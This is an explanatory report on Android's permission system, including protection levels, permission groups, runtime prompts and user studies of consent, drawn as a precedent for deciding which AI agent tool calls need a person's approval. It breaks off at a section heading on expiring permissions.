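# Mobile permission levels as a precedent for approving AI agent tools

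## How do phones limit what apps can do, and why compare that with AI agents?

Android and iOS, which run on nearly all of the world's smartphones, restrict what each app can reach. To read the user's contacts, record sound or send a text message, an app needs a permission, a named right that the operating system checks before the app can act. Android assigns every permission a protection level, which determines whether an app gets the permission automatically, after the user agrees, through a settings page, or only because a trusted party signed the app's code. iOS asks the user at the moment of use and requires the developer to state a reason.

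Builders of AI agents face a related task. An agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a user's goal, such as searching a mailbox and then writing a reply. Builders must decide which steps the agent may take on its own and which need a person's approval first, and several research groups have used phone permissions as a guide.

### The sandbox

Permissions only matter if an app can do very little without them. On a traditional desktop computer, a program runs with all the rights of the person using the machine. In *The Android Platform Security Model*, a description of Android's design by Google engineers, Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019) point out that malicious software on such a computer often doesn't need to break through any security barrier. Ransomware can encrypt a user's documents because the user's account is already allowed to change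 them.

Android gives each app its own rights, separate from those of the person using the phone. It does this with numbered user accounts, which Linux, the system at Android's core, has long used to keep apart people who share a computer. Android assigns each app such a number and runs the app in its own process, so the kernel (the innermost part of the system, which controls memory, files and devices) separates two apps as it would separate two people. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, an app that tries to read another app's data or dial the phone without permission fails because its account lacks the privilege. This confinement, called the sandbox, applies whatever programming language the developer used, and an app must generally break the kernel's security to escape it.

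### Permissions and the manifest

An app that never left its sandbox could do little of what people want from a phone, so permissions give apps controlled access to what is outside it. Google's *Permissions on Android* divides what permissions protect into restricted data, such as the contact list, and restricted actions, such as recording audio or connecting to a paired device. An app can take photos or pause music without declaring any permission, and Google advises developers to check whether they can avoid needing one before they declare it.

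Where no such route exists, the developer has to declare the permission in the manifest, a file that every Android app contains and that describes the app to the operating system and to the Google Play store. Google's *App manifest overview* gives the line that an app needs if it is to send text messages:

`<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.SEND_SMS"/>`

Listing a permission in the manifest requests it but does not grant it. The system grants some permissions automatically when the user installs the app. For others, the app must also ask while it is running, and if the user refuses, the app's attempts to use the protected function fail. An app cannot ask for a permission that its manifest leaves out, so the manifest limits which permissions the app can get. Google notes that the declaration also lets app stores and users see which permissions an app might request.

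Developers can also use the manifest to require other apps to have a permission before using their app's functions, and they can define a new permission for this purpose.

### Three parties

The user's answer to a prompt is the visible part of a larger approval process. Mayrhofer and colleagues name three parties to an ordinary action on an Android phone: the user, the app's developer, and the platform, meaning the operating system and in practice the company behind it. Their first rule is that an action goes ahead only if all three agree.

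For example, when a user shares a picture from one app to another, they consent by choosing the receiving app from a list. The first app's developer has consented in advance by writing code that offers the picture, and the second app's developer by writing code that accepts it. The platform consents by transferring the picture, and ensures that the receiving app gets only that picture.

The developer, the platform and the user each consent in a different way. The developer consents through code, which is digitally signed so that nobody else can alter it and pass it off as the developer's own. The platform consents through the rules it enforces. The user consents through prompts, settings and choices from a list. Mayrhofer and colleagues consider the user's consent by far the hardest to make meaningful, because most users are not experts and people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

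The developer's veto means a user cannot simply order one app to open up another app's data. The engineers argue that this limit also protects the user, because nobody can trick a user into giving away access that the user does not have. The platform's role is more awkward, because it is one of the three parties to the agreement and also enforces it. Mayrhofer and colleagues answer that Android consists of many components that limit one another, though they concede that some components still hold more power than this ideal allows.

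### Target version

Google has changed Android's permission rules many times. If every new rule applied to every app at once, many apps written for the old rules would stop working when a phone was updated. To avoid this, Google uses the target version, a number that identifies the Android release the developer built and tested the app for. According to *&lt;uses-sdk&gt;*, Google's reference page for this setting, a phone with a newer release can switch on "compatibility behaviors" and continue to treat the app as the older release would have.

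As a result, two apps on the same phone can be subject to different rules. When Android 6 began asking users for the more sensitive permissions during use, the change was compulsory only for apps that targeted Android 6 or later. Google's *Behavior changes* describes a similar case in Android 17, the current release. An app that targets Android 17 needs a new permission to freely contact other devices on the home network, such as smart-home equipment, unless it lets the user choose the device from a system list. An app on the same phone that targets Android 16 does not need that permission. Google's list for Android 17 also includes changes that apply to all apps, whichever release they target, such as a new limit on access to end-to-end encrypted messages.

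A developer could, in principle, avoid a new rule forever by continuing to target an old version of Android. The Play store mostly prevents this by setting a minimum target that rises over time. Since 31 August 2026, Google has required new phone apps and updates to target at least Android 16, with extensions available until 1 November. If an existing app targets anything older than Android 15, the store hides it from new users whose phones run a later release than the app's target. The minimum still trails the newest release, so a developer who publishes an update in December 2026 can target Android 16 and leave the home-network permission for later. The minimum also applies only to apps distributed through the Play store, and Android allows people to install apps from elsewhere.

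The release date of an Android permission rule is only the earliest date it could protect anyone. How widely it applies depends on which Android version each phone runs and which version each app declares as its target.

### Agents, tools and approval prompts

A language model on its own produces text. When someone wants a job done, the model lists the steps and the person carries them out, such as opening the calendar and sending the email (Granados, 2026, on the Agentic AI Foundation's website). An agent takes those steps itself. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

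A tool is a function with defined inputs, such as one that queries a calendar or sends an email. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The agent runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, reads the request, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

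Suppose a user types, "Answer Priya's email about moving our meeting, and update my calendar." The runtime passes this to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model first calls a tool that searches the mailbox for messages from Priya, then one that retrieves the conversation, in which she proposes Thursday at three. It calls a calendar tool to check whether that time is free and, if it is, calls another to move the meeting. For the reply, it might use a tool like `create_draft`, which Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists for its Gmail service. The inputs are the recipients, the subject and the text, plus the identifier of Priya's message so that the draft becomes a reply. The tool returns the new draft's identifier, and the model tells the user that the job is done.

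The model chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one rather than following a sequence written in advance, so if Priya had proposed two alternative dates, it would have made different calls. The steps also differ in how they can affect the user. A search changes nothing, a wrong calendar entry is a nuisance the user can correct, and a draft stays in the mailbox until somebody sends it. But if the agent has a tool that sends the email directly, a mistake reaches Priya before the user has seen it.

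An approval prompt is the usual safeguard at such a point. The runtime shows the user the requested tool call and waits for a yes or a no before running it. Pausing at all five calls would leave the user supervising much of a simple errand, but without any pauses the model's calls would run unchecked. A designer can instead sort the tools into approval classes, each with one rule: run automatically, ask first, require special authorisation, or refuse.

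### Where the tools come from

An agent and its tools can come from different companies. In the example, one company might supply the agent, another the mail tools and a third the calendar. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting them. A service such as Gmail connects through an MCP server, which Google's *MCP Reference* describes as a proxy between the outside service and the AI application. The application, such as Claude or ChatGPT, acts as the host and opens a separate connection to each server. Any application that follows the standard can use any server that follows it, and the protocol's own introduction compares MCP to a USB-C port.

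The standard has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which announces the fifth version of the specification, reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the standard's software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

Model Context Protocol (2026), a specification for connecting AI agents to tools, recommends that there always be a human "with the ability to deny tool invocations" and that applications make clear which tools the model can use. Both are worded as "should" rather than "must", and the specification deliberately leaves the form of interaction open. Application developers therefore decide when to ask for approval.

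### The parts side by side

With both systems laid out, the comparison that designers draw looks like this:

| On a phone | In an agent system | Role |
|---|---|---|
| App | Agent | Acts for the user without having the user's full trust |
| Permission | Tool | Opens one particular capability |
| Operating system | Agent runtime | Stands between the request and the resource, and enforces the rule |
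| App developer | Tool provider | Supplies code from outside |
| Permission prompt | Approval prompt | Lets the user allow or refuse |

Two of these pairs match less closely than they appear to in the table. A permission is a right and a tool is a function, so the closer counterpart of a permission is the agent's right to call a given tool. App developers also differ from tool providers, because an app developer writes the software that asks for access, while a tool provider writes the software that the agent asks to use.

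Pirch and colleagues make a different comparison, between agents and operating systems in general. The model takes the place of the human user, as an actor the system should not trust, and tools correspond to the requests that programs make of the kernel. The runtime has the same role in both comparisons and must enforce the rules even when an attacker has manipulated the model. Pirch and colleagues also compare agents with phones directly. They suggest that add-ons for agents could declare the permissions they need, so that a weather forecast add-on would have no access to private email.

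Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that deployed agents such as ChatGPT already adapt permission models from earlier systems, although they think those models fit agents poorly. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) cite Android as an example of a check in the right place. At the boundary between an app and a protected service, the system can detect that the app is requesting the contact list, which it could not work out from single taps and keystrokes.

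Designers of AI agents look to phones because Google and Apple have spent nearly two decades sorting app capabilities by risk, on billions of devices. Researchers have followed this work closely for most of that time and have recorded how people answered permission prompts and what apps did with the access they got.

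## What do Android's protection levels and permission groups mean?

A permission's protection level is a short label in its definition, such as `normal` or `dangerous`. Google chooses the label for each of Android's built-in permissions, and the Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules forbid phone makers from omitting, altering or ignoring any of these permissions. App developers choose the level for permissions they define.

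According to Google's Android Developers documentation, a permission's protection level describes its potential risk and sets the procedure for deciding whether an app gets it. These are separate questions, because a designer might agree that reading the contact list is risky and still not know whether to ask the user or to admit only apps from certain companies.

The procedure for granting permissions at a given protection level can change while the level keeps its name, as happened with Android's dangerous permissions. Google defines a dangerous permission as one that the system "might not automatically grant", without specifying whether the system asks the user to confirm or does something else. Up to Android 5.1, users accepted all of an app's dangerous permissions when they installed it. Since Android 6, apps have had to ask for them during use.

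### The base types

Each protection level consists of a base type, sometimes followed by flags that modify it.

A permission has the `normal` level unless its developer chooses another. Google uses this level for isolated features with minimal risk to the user, the system and other apps, such as changing the wallpaper. The system grants normal permissions at installation without asking the user, but there is still a record of which apps hold them. AICP's *Android permissions for system developers*, a copy of a guide from Android's source code, notes that anyone can list the apps able to send data over the network by checking which ones hold the internet access permission.

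The `dangerous` level covers access to private data and control over the device that could harm the user, such as reading the calendar, recording audio and finding the phone's location. The user normally decides whether to grant these permissions, but the system grants some in advance to a few apps, such as the default text-message app, so that basic functions work on a new phone. For other dangerous permissions, the user's approval isn't enough. An app cannot hold the permission to send text messages until the program that installed it, usually an app store, has put that permission on an allowlist. If the installer doesn't specify which of these permissions to allowlist, they are all allowlisted.

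The system grants a `signature` permission only to apps signed with the same certificate as the app that defined the permission. (A certificate identifies the holder of a signing key.) If the certificates match, the system grants the permission without telling the user. A company can use this to let two of its own apps exchange data. The operating system also defines signature permissions, which apps signed by the phone's maker can hold. Services such as autofill accept connections only from a caller that holds a particular signature permission, which only the system holds.

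An old copy of the documentation, *permission element*, lists only these three types and `signatureOrSystem`. Android granted `signatureOrSystem` permissions to apps with the right signature and to any app in a dedicated folder of the system image, the files that the manufacturer installs on the phone. Google deprecated the type in Android 6 and now treats it as an old name for `signature|privileged`.

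The newest base type is `internal`, which first appeared in a preview of Android 12, according to Android Developers' *Class android.content.pm.PermissionInfo* (2021). Only the flags on an internal permission determine which apps qualify for it, so a matching signature is not enough. Zhang, in *Add internal as a new permission protection level*, the note accompanying the code change, explains that this allows permissions tied solely to a role. A role is a named job on the phone, such as note-taking app, with its own requirements and privileges. For instance, the permission to take a screenshot for a note has the level `internal|role` and is for the app with the notes role.

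### How flags change a level

A flag names another kind of app that can receive the permission. Android has more than twenty, including these:

| Flag | Who can also get the permission |
|---|---|
| `privileged` | Preinstalled apps in a protected part of the system image |
| `preinstalled` | Any app that came with the phone |
| `appop` | Apps for which the user switches it on, usually in a settings page |
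| `role` | The app that holds a particular role |
| `knownSigner` | Apps signed with a certificate on a list |
| `pre23` | Apps that target a release before Android 6 |
| `development` | Apps to which someone grants it by a developer command |

The vertical bar in `signature|privileged` means "or", so an app gets the permission if it has the right signature or is a privileged app. More generally, according to AICP's copy of the guide, the system grants a permission to an app that qualifies under any of the listed levels. Each extra flag therefore usually makes the permission easier to get.

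Android stores a protection level and its flags as a single number. Its source code, in a copy kept by the e Foundation, assigns 2 to `signature` and 16 to `privileged`, so `signature|privileged` is 18. The system reads the base type from the lowest four binary digits, which can hold values from 0 to 15, and the flags from the rest. This let Google add exceptions for years without redefining the base types.

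With few exceptions, Android accepts flags only on `signature` and `internal` permissions. Google therefore starts with a permission closed to ordinary apps and uses flags to open it in the cases it chooses. The `instant` flag, which concerns apps that run without installation, can also accompany `dangerous`.

The documentation does not always separate base types from flags. Android Developers lists `knownSigner` in a table of base types, but in the code it is a flag with an attached list of trusted certificates. Google's overview calls `appop` the protection level of special permissions, such as drawing over other apps, but in the operating system's manifest it is one flag among several. For example, the permission for broad access to the phone's shared files has the protection level `signature|appop|preinstalled`.

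The `appop` flag is for capabilities that very few apps should have. The guide describes the granting process as deliberately "heavy weight", so that the user has to understand what the app is requesting. It also warns that most of these permissions have exceptions of their own. One permission, for reading the access logs of an app's files, breaks the "any of" rule because the app must hold the permission and the user must also have turned on the switch for it.

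### A worked example

Suppose a small company publishes Ridgeline, an invented hiking app, through the Play store. It targets the current release of Android, and its manifest contains these lines:

```
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.INTERNET"/>
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.VIBRATE"/>
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION"/>
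<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION"/>
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW"/>
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.LOCATION_BYPASS"/>
```

The app wants precise location, which Android calls fine location. It also declares approximate, or coarse, location because Google expects apps that want the precise kind to request both. `SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW` is the permission to draw over other apps. `LOCATION_BYPASS` lets emergency and driver-assistance apps override the phone's location settings, and Google does not offer it to outside developers. The requests have different fates:

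| Request | Level | At installation | At first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | normal | Granted | Works, no prompt |
| Vibration | normal | Granted | Works, no prompt |
| Precise location | dangerous | Not granted | Prompt; the user decides |
| Drawing over other apps | signature, with five flags | Not granted | Settings page; the user decides |
| Overriding location settings | signature, privileged | Not granted | Fails; nobody can approve it |

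Ridgeline installs with only two of the permissions it requests. When the hiker first taps a button to show their position on the map, the app requests location access and the system displays the prompt. If the hiker agrees, Ridgeline receives their location while it is on screen, but it needs another permission to keep receiving it in the background. If the hiker keeps refusing, the system eventually stops showing the prompt and denies later requests automatically.

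Android Developers' *Manifest.permission* gives the level for drawing over other apps as `signature|setup|appop|installer|pre23|development`. Only `appop` applies to Ridgeline, because the app lacks the platform's signature, doesn't set up new phones or install other apps, and targets a release later than Android 6, and nobody has used a developer command to grant it the permission. When the hiker turns on a floating direction arrow, Ridgeline checks whether it may draw over other apps and, since it may not, opens the permission's settings page. The arrow works only after the hiker turns on the switch there.

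The last request fails permanently. Android Open Source Project's *AndroidManifest.xml*, the manifest in which Google defines the built-in permissions, gives `LOCATION_BYPASS` the level `signature|privileged`, and Ridgeline meets neither condition. The hiker sees no prompt and has no switch to turn the permission on. If a phone maker had preinstalled the same app in the protected part of the system image and allowlisted this permission for it, the app would have had the permission from the start, also without a prompt.

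### Permission groups

Ridgeline's two location permissions share a single prompt because they belong to the same permission group. Android groups permissions so that it can ask users fewer questions. According to the guide for system developers, there are too many runtime permissions for users to manage individually, so Android presents related ones together.

*Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 dangerous permissions in nine groups for Android 6: calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone, phone, sensors, text messages and storage. The permission prompt named the group. If an app already held one permission in a group and later requested another, the system granted it without asking the user.

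Some of these groups were broad. An update could add the permission to send text messages to an app that could already receive them, and the user would see no new prompt. The phone group included making calls, reading the call history and reading the phone's state. Many apps read the phone's state to identify the device or notice an incoming call. Few users who approved that would have expected the app to be able to add the other two permissions without asking.

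Google narrowed these group grants in several steps. At first, approving one permission gave the app every permission in that group listed in its manifest. For apps that target Android 8 or later, the system grants only what the app has requested, though a later request for another permission in the group still succeeds without a prompt. In Android 9, Google moved the call history permissions out of the phone group into their own group. The permission to make calls stayed in the phone group, so an app with access to the phone's state could still get it without a prompt. In Android 13, Google replaced the single permission to read shared storage with separate ones for images, video and audio.

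Google also stopped publishing the groups in the operating system's manifest, where developers would look for them. The manifest now puts the built-in runtime permissions under a group called `UNDEFINED`, with a comment that the real grouping "is not accessible to apps". A separate system component that manages permissions holds the actual list. Google warns developers that permissions can change groups at any time without notice, not only with a new release.

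Developers should request each permission when the app needs it and not rely on an earlier approval. A user who approves "contacts" approves everything in that group, including permissions the app has not yet requested, and Google can later change what the group contains.

### How often apps gained permissions silently

Calciati and colleagues examined how much apps benefited from this rule. They collected releases from ApkPure, an independent app store, and Google Play releases from AndroZoo, a research archive at the University of Luxembourg. After discarding unreadable files, they had 2,865,553 releases, from which they excluded those targeting versions before Android 6. They compared each remaining release with the previous one available for the same app. If the newer manifest added a dangerous permission from a group that the older manifest already used, they counted that permission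 as automatically granted.

They found at least one such permission in about 17% of the ApkPure apps (2,135 apps) and about 7% of the AndroZoo apps (55,442 apps). The method simulates a user who had approved everything the earlier release requested. A user who had refused would have had no approval to carry over.

The headline figures also seem to include many requests that gave apps no new access. In AndroZoo, 39,737 apps requested permission to read shared storage although their existing permission to write to it already allowed reading. Calciati and colleagues leave such cases out of their charts, and the grants left in the charts total roughly 24,000 in AndroZoo and 1,550 in ApkPure. Even if each grant belonged to a different app, the shares would be closer to 3% and 12%. Those are still large numbers of apps, and the grants include access to precise location, contacts and the content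 of text messages.

An app may request a permission and never use it, so the researchers next searched the code for functions that depend on the new permissions. They confirmed use in at least 56% of cases, and in around three quarters of cases for precise location and for reading text messages. Actual use could be higher, because their tools could miss code that an app runs.

Finally, they ran 400 app files by hand while recording network traffic, and inspected the code of some of the most suspicious ones. At least 12% of the apps sent out the user's exact location, obtained through an automatic grant. About a third of the receiving domains seemed to belong to third parties, mostly advertising companies. The apps' privacy policies disclosed the collection, but the researchers judged that none of these apps, which included a currency calculator, needed the exact location.

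Other cases were worse. A children's quiz about good manners requested access to the list of accounts on the phone, and a release two days later added access to the contacts, which was in the same permission group. The new release uploaded the entire contact list as soon as the app started. A keyboard app with more than 100 million installations gained access to the call history because it already had access to the phone's state. It contained code that sent the history to the company's servers, though ordinary use did not trigger that code.

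The hand-inspected sample is too small and selective to show how common such abuse was, but the cases do show that the risk was real and that the grouping caused it. Each permission had the `dangerous` label, which was supposed to mean that the user would be asked, but the group rule removed that prompt. Calciati and colleagues suggest alerting the user when an updated app uses a permission it gained this way, which would keep users better informed without bringing back every prompt.

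### One scale or several tests?

Android's `normal` and `dangerous` levels rank permissions by severity, meaning how much harm an app could do to the user, with `dangerous` the more severe. The level names and their numbers in the code, which run from 0 for `normal` to 3 for `signatureOrSystem`, can make `signature` look like the next step up in severity.

`signature` and `knownSigner` depend on who signed the app, while `privileged` and `preinstalled` depend on how the app got onto the phone. The `appop` flag marks unusual power, and `role` depends on the job the app does. `pre23` depends on how old an Android release the app targets, which concerns compatibility and has little to do with risk. `internal` has the number 4, but it doesn't rank above the other levels in risk, because by itself it doesn't indicate how harmful a permission could be.

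Android's protection level numbers are codes for procedures, and comparing their size gives no reliable ranking. Android Open Source Project's *Add internal protection and role protection level to TestProtectionFlagsActivity* fixes a test that would have treated `internal` as `normal`, because it used only some of the level's binary digits, and for `internal` those digits came to zero, the code for `normal`.

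Android stores some information about harm outside the protection level. The permission to send text messages is `dangerous`, like the permission to read the calendar, but a separate field in its definition marks that it can cost the user money. Google's pages sometimes reduce the scheme to a single distinction. The Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions* uses "normal permissions" for all permissions that aren't dangerous, including signature permissions. This makes sense only if the distinction is whether the user sees a prompt.

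The labels are fairly exact as instructions to the operating system, but they are a dependable rating of risk only for permissions that an ordinary app can get without the user opening the settings. For the rest, they mostly reflect whom Google trusts. Google denies outside developers the permission to override a phone's location settings, and also the permission to change the speed of screen animations. Yet an outside app can read the user's entire contact list after one tap on a prompt.

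## Did people decide better once prompts moved from installation to use?

When Android began asking for dangerous permissions during use, people noticed the requests more, and the access apps got came closer to what people wanted. There is little evidence that they understood the permissions any better. One of these can improve without the others, since someone can read a prompt and misjudge what it covers, or understand it well and still give an approval that also applies at times when they would have refused.

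### The list at installation

Before Android 6, a user who chose an app in Google's store, then called the Android Market, saw a final page listing the app's permissions before installing it. Large headings gave broad categories such as "Phone calls", smaller text described each permission, and tapping an entry opened a longer explanation. The user had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation, so nobody could install a messaging app but refuse it access to their contacts. Google asked only at this point because it expected people who saw too many prompts to start tapping OK on all of them.

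*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether this page worked as a warning. In a survey of 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. People tend to overstate their caution in surveys, so the researchers also watched 25 people install a coupon app on their own phones in a coffee shop. The researchers introduced themselves only as computer science students and didn't mention security.

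Of the 24 people in the laboratory study whose attention the researchers could assess, four (17%) looked at the permissions. Ten didn't look but knew that the page listed them, and the other ten didn't know. Three of those who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. With so small a sample, the true share who looked could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%, but the survey used a different method and also got a figure close to 17%.

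Reading the list didn't help much if the reader misunderstood it. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only eight of 302 people (2.6%) got all three right, and the average score was 21%. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though about half of all answers included something correct. Many people seemed to go by the large category heading. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app place calls.

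In the laboratory, the researchers asked people whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. To rule this out, a user would have to know that one of Android's 134 permissions at the time was specifically for sending messages, and notice that it was missing from the list. One participant with some experience writing Android apps got the question wrong for this reason. The researchers themselves learned only after writing their quiz that any app could view and edit the phone's photos without a permission.

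The permission list affected some people's choices. More than half of the survey respondents said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions, although only five of the 25 laboratory participants could describe such a case in detail. Two of those five did very badly when asked to explain permissions, so they had acted on a warning they didn't understand. Felt and colleagues concluded that the list failed most users but informed a minority, who might protect others by writing reviews. They advised against letting users approve permissions one by one until people understood them better, because more choices would complicate the screen without giving users more real control.

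### What apps did after installation

The installation page also didn't show when an app would use its access. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android that recorded each time an app requested something protected by a permission. The apps already had their permissions, so these requests produced no prompts. Over one week the researchers logged 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day.

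About 75% of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off. Many were trivial, and the most common was a check for a network connection. But apps also looked up people's locations at these times. Android displayed an icon when an app used GPS, but the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests because apps mostly used data about phone masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks instead.

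At the end of the week, the researchers showed each participant screenshots from moments when an app had made a more sensitive request, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, and the whole group would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests shown. The share was 29% when the app was visible and 43% when it was not. The most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data. The answers probably overstate how much people would block in practice, because the choices were hypothetical and refusing had no consequences for the participants.

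Asking every time was impractical because each person would have faced about 5,000 prompts a day, even if Android had asked only when an app was about to receive sensitive data. Wijesekera and colleagues also argued against asking only the first time, as iOS already did, because a user might approve a request that made sense at that moment and never learn that the app kept using the same access while the phone was in their pocket.

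### How Android 6 changed the procedure

Google nevertheless adopted this approach, which researchers call "ask on first use", in Android 6 in 2015. An app starts without its dangerous permissions and requests each one while running, as Ridgeline did for the hiker's location. Android then stores the user's answer. A messaging app that gets the microphone for dictation can keep using it without another prompt until the user changes the setting. If the user refuses, dictation doesn't work, but the rest of the app can.

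The developer controls when the prompt appears. An app can request microphone access when the user taps a button that obviously needs it, or it can request every permission when it first opens, before the user has seen what it does. Prompting at first launch gives the user little more context than the old installation list did.

On Android 6, an app that targeted an earlier release could still get all the permissions it listed at installation, although the user could later switch off individual ones in the settings. People who upgraded an existing phone saw the new prompts only for apps they installed afterwards. The change therefore spread slowly. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, report that in March 2017 only 34% of Android users had Android 6 or later.

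### Noticing and understanding

A prompt that interrupts a task and waits for an answer is much harder to miss than a list above an install button. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2012 attention test on the new prompts, but people's behaviour suggests that they noticed them. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. An app on the participants' own phones asked for their reasons just after they answered some of the prompts. They said in only about 2% of cases that they hadn't known they were making the choice. Wanting the prompt to go away was one of their reasons for granting 10% of the permissions they granted.

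Moving prompts from installation to use removed the chance to compare apps' permissions on the installation page. By the time a prompt appears, the user has already chosen the app and is trying to do something with it. Participants said that permissions had influenced only 5% of their decisions to install an app.

The evidence that people understood what they were deciding is weaker. Their reasons suggest that they connected requests with what the app was for. In 68% of grants, they said they wanted a feature that needed the permission, and the most common reason for refusing was that the app shouldn't need it. But judging whether a request fits an app is easier than knowing what the permission covers. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* that the system's prompts contain too little information for people to understand what a permission allows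 or its risks. Only 6.1% of the users they studied correctly understood the scope of permission groups.

At the end of the six weeks, Bonné and colleagues asked people about their permissions by describing the data an app could reach instead of naming the permission. For storage, they asked, for example, how comfortable someone would be with a particular app seeing the pictures on their phone, without mentioning that the person had already given that app storage access. Of the four permissions they asked about, storage made people the most uncomfortable. The researchers suggest that some people had thought "storage" meant that the app could save its own files.

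The 2012 quiz and these later studies measured different things, so comparing them can't show whether understanding rose or fell, but the later studies show that it was still poor after the change. Moving the prompt gave people a better idea of why an app was requesting access, but the prompt still described that access in a few words.

### Did the answers match what people wanted?

In the study by Bonné and colleagues, participants denied 16% of requests. The rate was highest for the microphone, at 23%, and was about 10% for the calendar. About half of the participants denied at least one request. Under the old procedure, people could refuse a permission only by not installing the app.

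Immediately after granting a permission, people said in 10% of cases that they minded the app having it. At the end of the study, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the past grants that the researchers asked about. The difference does not necessarily show regret, because the later question specified the data involved, was hypothetical, and sometimes concerned apps that people had installed before the study began. Some of the discomfort probably came from learning what they had approved.

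A denial rate can't show whether people made good decisions. To measure that, researchers need to know what the same person would want on later occasions. For a 2017 paper, Wijesekera and colleagues collected this information from 131 people over six weeks. About once a day, a prompt on each participant's modified phone asked whether they would have allowed a sensitive request that an app had just made. The phones still ran Android 5.1, so the researchers simulated asking on first use. They applied each person's first answer about an app and a permission to that app's later requests for the same permission, and counted how often it matched the person's later answers.

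They compared this with the old procedure, under which the system allowed every request once the user had installed the app. They also trained a classifier, a program that learns from past answers to predict new ones. These are the median shares of answers that each approach got right:

| Approach | Everyone | People whose answers depended on context | People who nearly always gave the same answer |
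|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything at installation | 25% | 44% | 6% |
| Ask on first use | 85% | 64% | 93% |
| Classifier, after 12 prompts | 97% | about 80% | close to 100% |

Asking on first use was a large improvement, but much of its success came from the 53% of participants who would have given the same answer almost every time. For the other 47%, whose answers depended on whether they could tell that the app was running, the first answer was wrong about a third of the time. Someone who lets a shopping app find the nearest branch may not want it to check their location at night. The stored answer sometimes allowed what the person would have refused and sometimes blocked what they would have allowed.

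Android's real permission system may do worse than the simulation. An app can trigger the prompt with a harmless request, such as a check on which location services the phone has, and the user's approval then covers later requests for the location itself. Wijesekera and colleagues excluded such harmless requests and treat their figure for ask-on-first-use as an upper limit. But more than half of their prompts concerned lists of nearby Wi-Fi networks, so the results depend heavily on one kind of access that few people think about.

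The classifier worked better because it took account of the circumstances. It started with a model trained on other people's answers, so it could predict a new user's answers straight away. It then prompted that user about new combinations of app, permission and visibility (whether there was any sign that the app was running), and used how often they refused in each situation to predict later answers. It also estimated how reliable each prediction was, so a phone could prompt the user when the prediction was doubtful. For ten of the 131 participants, some predictions remained doubtful after 12 prompts, and the classifier was right only about 60% of the time for this group. The researchers suggest limiting the number of prompts for such people and accepting more errors.

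Refusing was easy in this experiment because it had no effect on the app. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, therefore built a classifier into Android 6 that actually withheld data, and had 37 people use it on their main phone for a week. To keep apps from crashing, the system gave them harmless substitutes, such as a recording of whale song in place of sound from the microphone. The classifier matched people's wishes 95% of the time, compared with 80% for ask on first use.

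Participants in this live test refused 24% of requests, compared with 60% in the 2017 experiment. The studies covered different permissions, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap also fits the suspicion that people refuse more when refusing has no consequences for them. The error rate for ask-on-first-use was similar in both studies, at 15% to 20%, so it doesn't seem to depend on the questions being hypothetical.

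### A larger study, and unexpected requests

The studies described so far were small and took place mainly in the United States. For *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,719 people in ten countries and regions through online advertisements and recorded their decisions on their own phones for 30 days. Google researchers worked on this study, as they did on the one by Bonné and colleagues. Participants made about 36,000 decisions and denied 16.7% of requests, almost the same share as in 2017. The average denial rate was 12% in the United States and 25% in Argentina. Microphone requests again had the highest denial rate, at 30%.

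Among participants in the United States, denial rates for some permissions had changed since 2017, falling from 15% to 8.5% for location and rising from 10% to about 22% for the calendar. The calendar increase is somewhat uncertain because the 2017 rate was based on fewer than 15 denials.

People were much more likely to deny requests they did not expect. Cao and colleagues asked participants, just after they had answered a prompt, whether they had expected the app to request that permission. Participants denied 12.2% of the requests they had expected and 26.9% of those they had not. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for country, age, education, the type of permission and several other factors. Developers can influence expectations by explaining a request, and people denied fewer of the requests that came with an explanation.

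People were much worse at predicting requests when they installed an app than when they were using it. For each of the six permissions that apps requested most, in at least two thirds of cases a participant expected a request that the app did not make during the study. Once they were using the apps, participants said they had expected 72% of the requests that appeared. This is the best evidence that asking during use helps, since people had learned something about the app by then. But they reported their expectations after seeing the prompt, which may have made the request seem more predictable than it was.

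Designers can't count on users to refuse requests that surprise them. In the same survey, people approved nearly three quarters of the requests they hadn't expected, or about one in five of all requests. Some of those approvals were surely sensible, because a prompt can make a user aware of a useful feature.

### Permissions that expire

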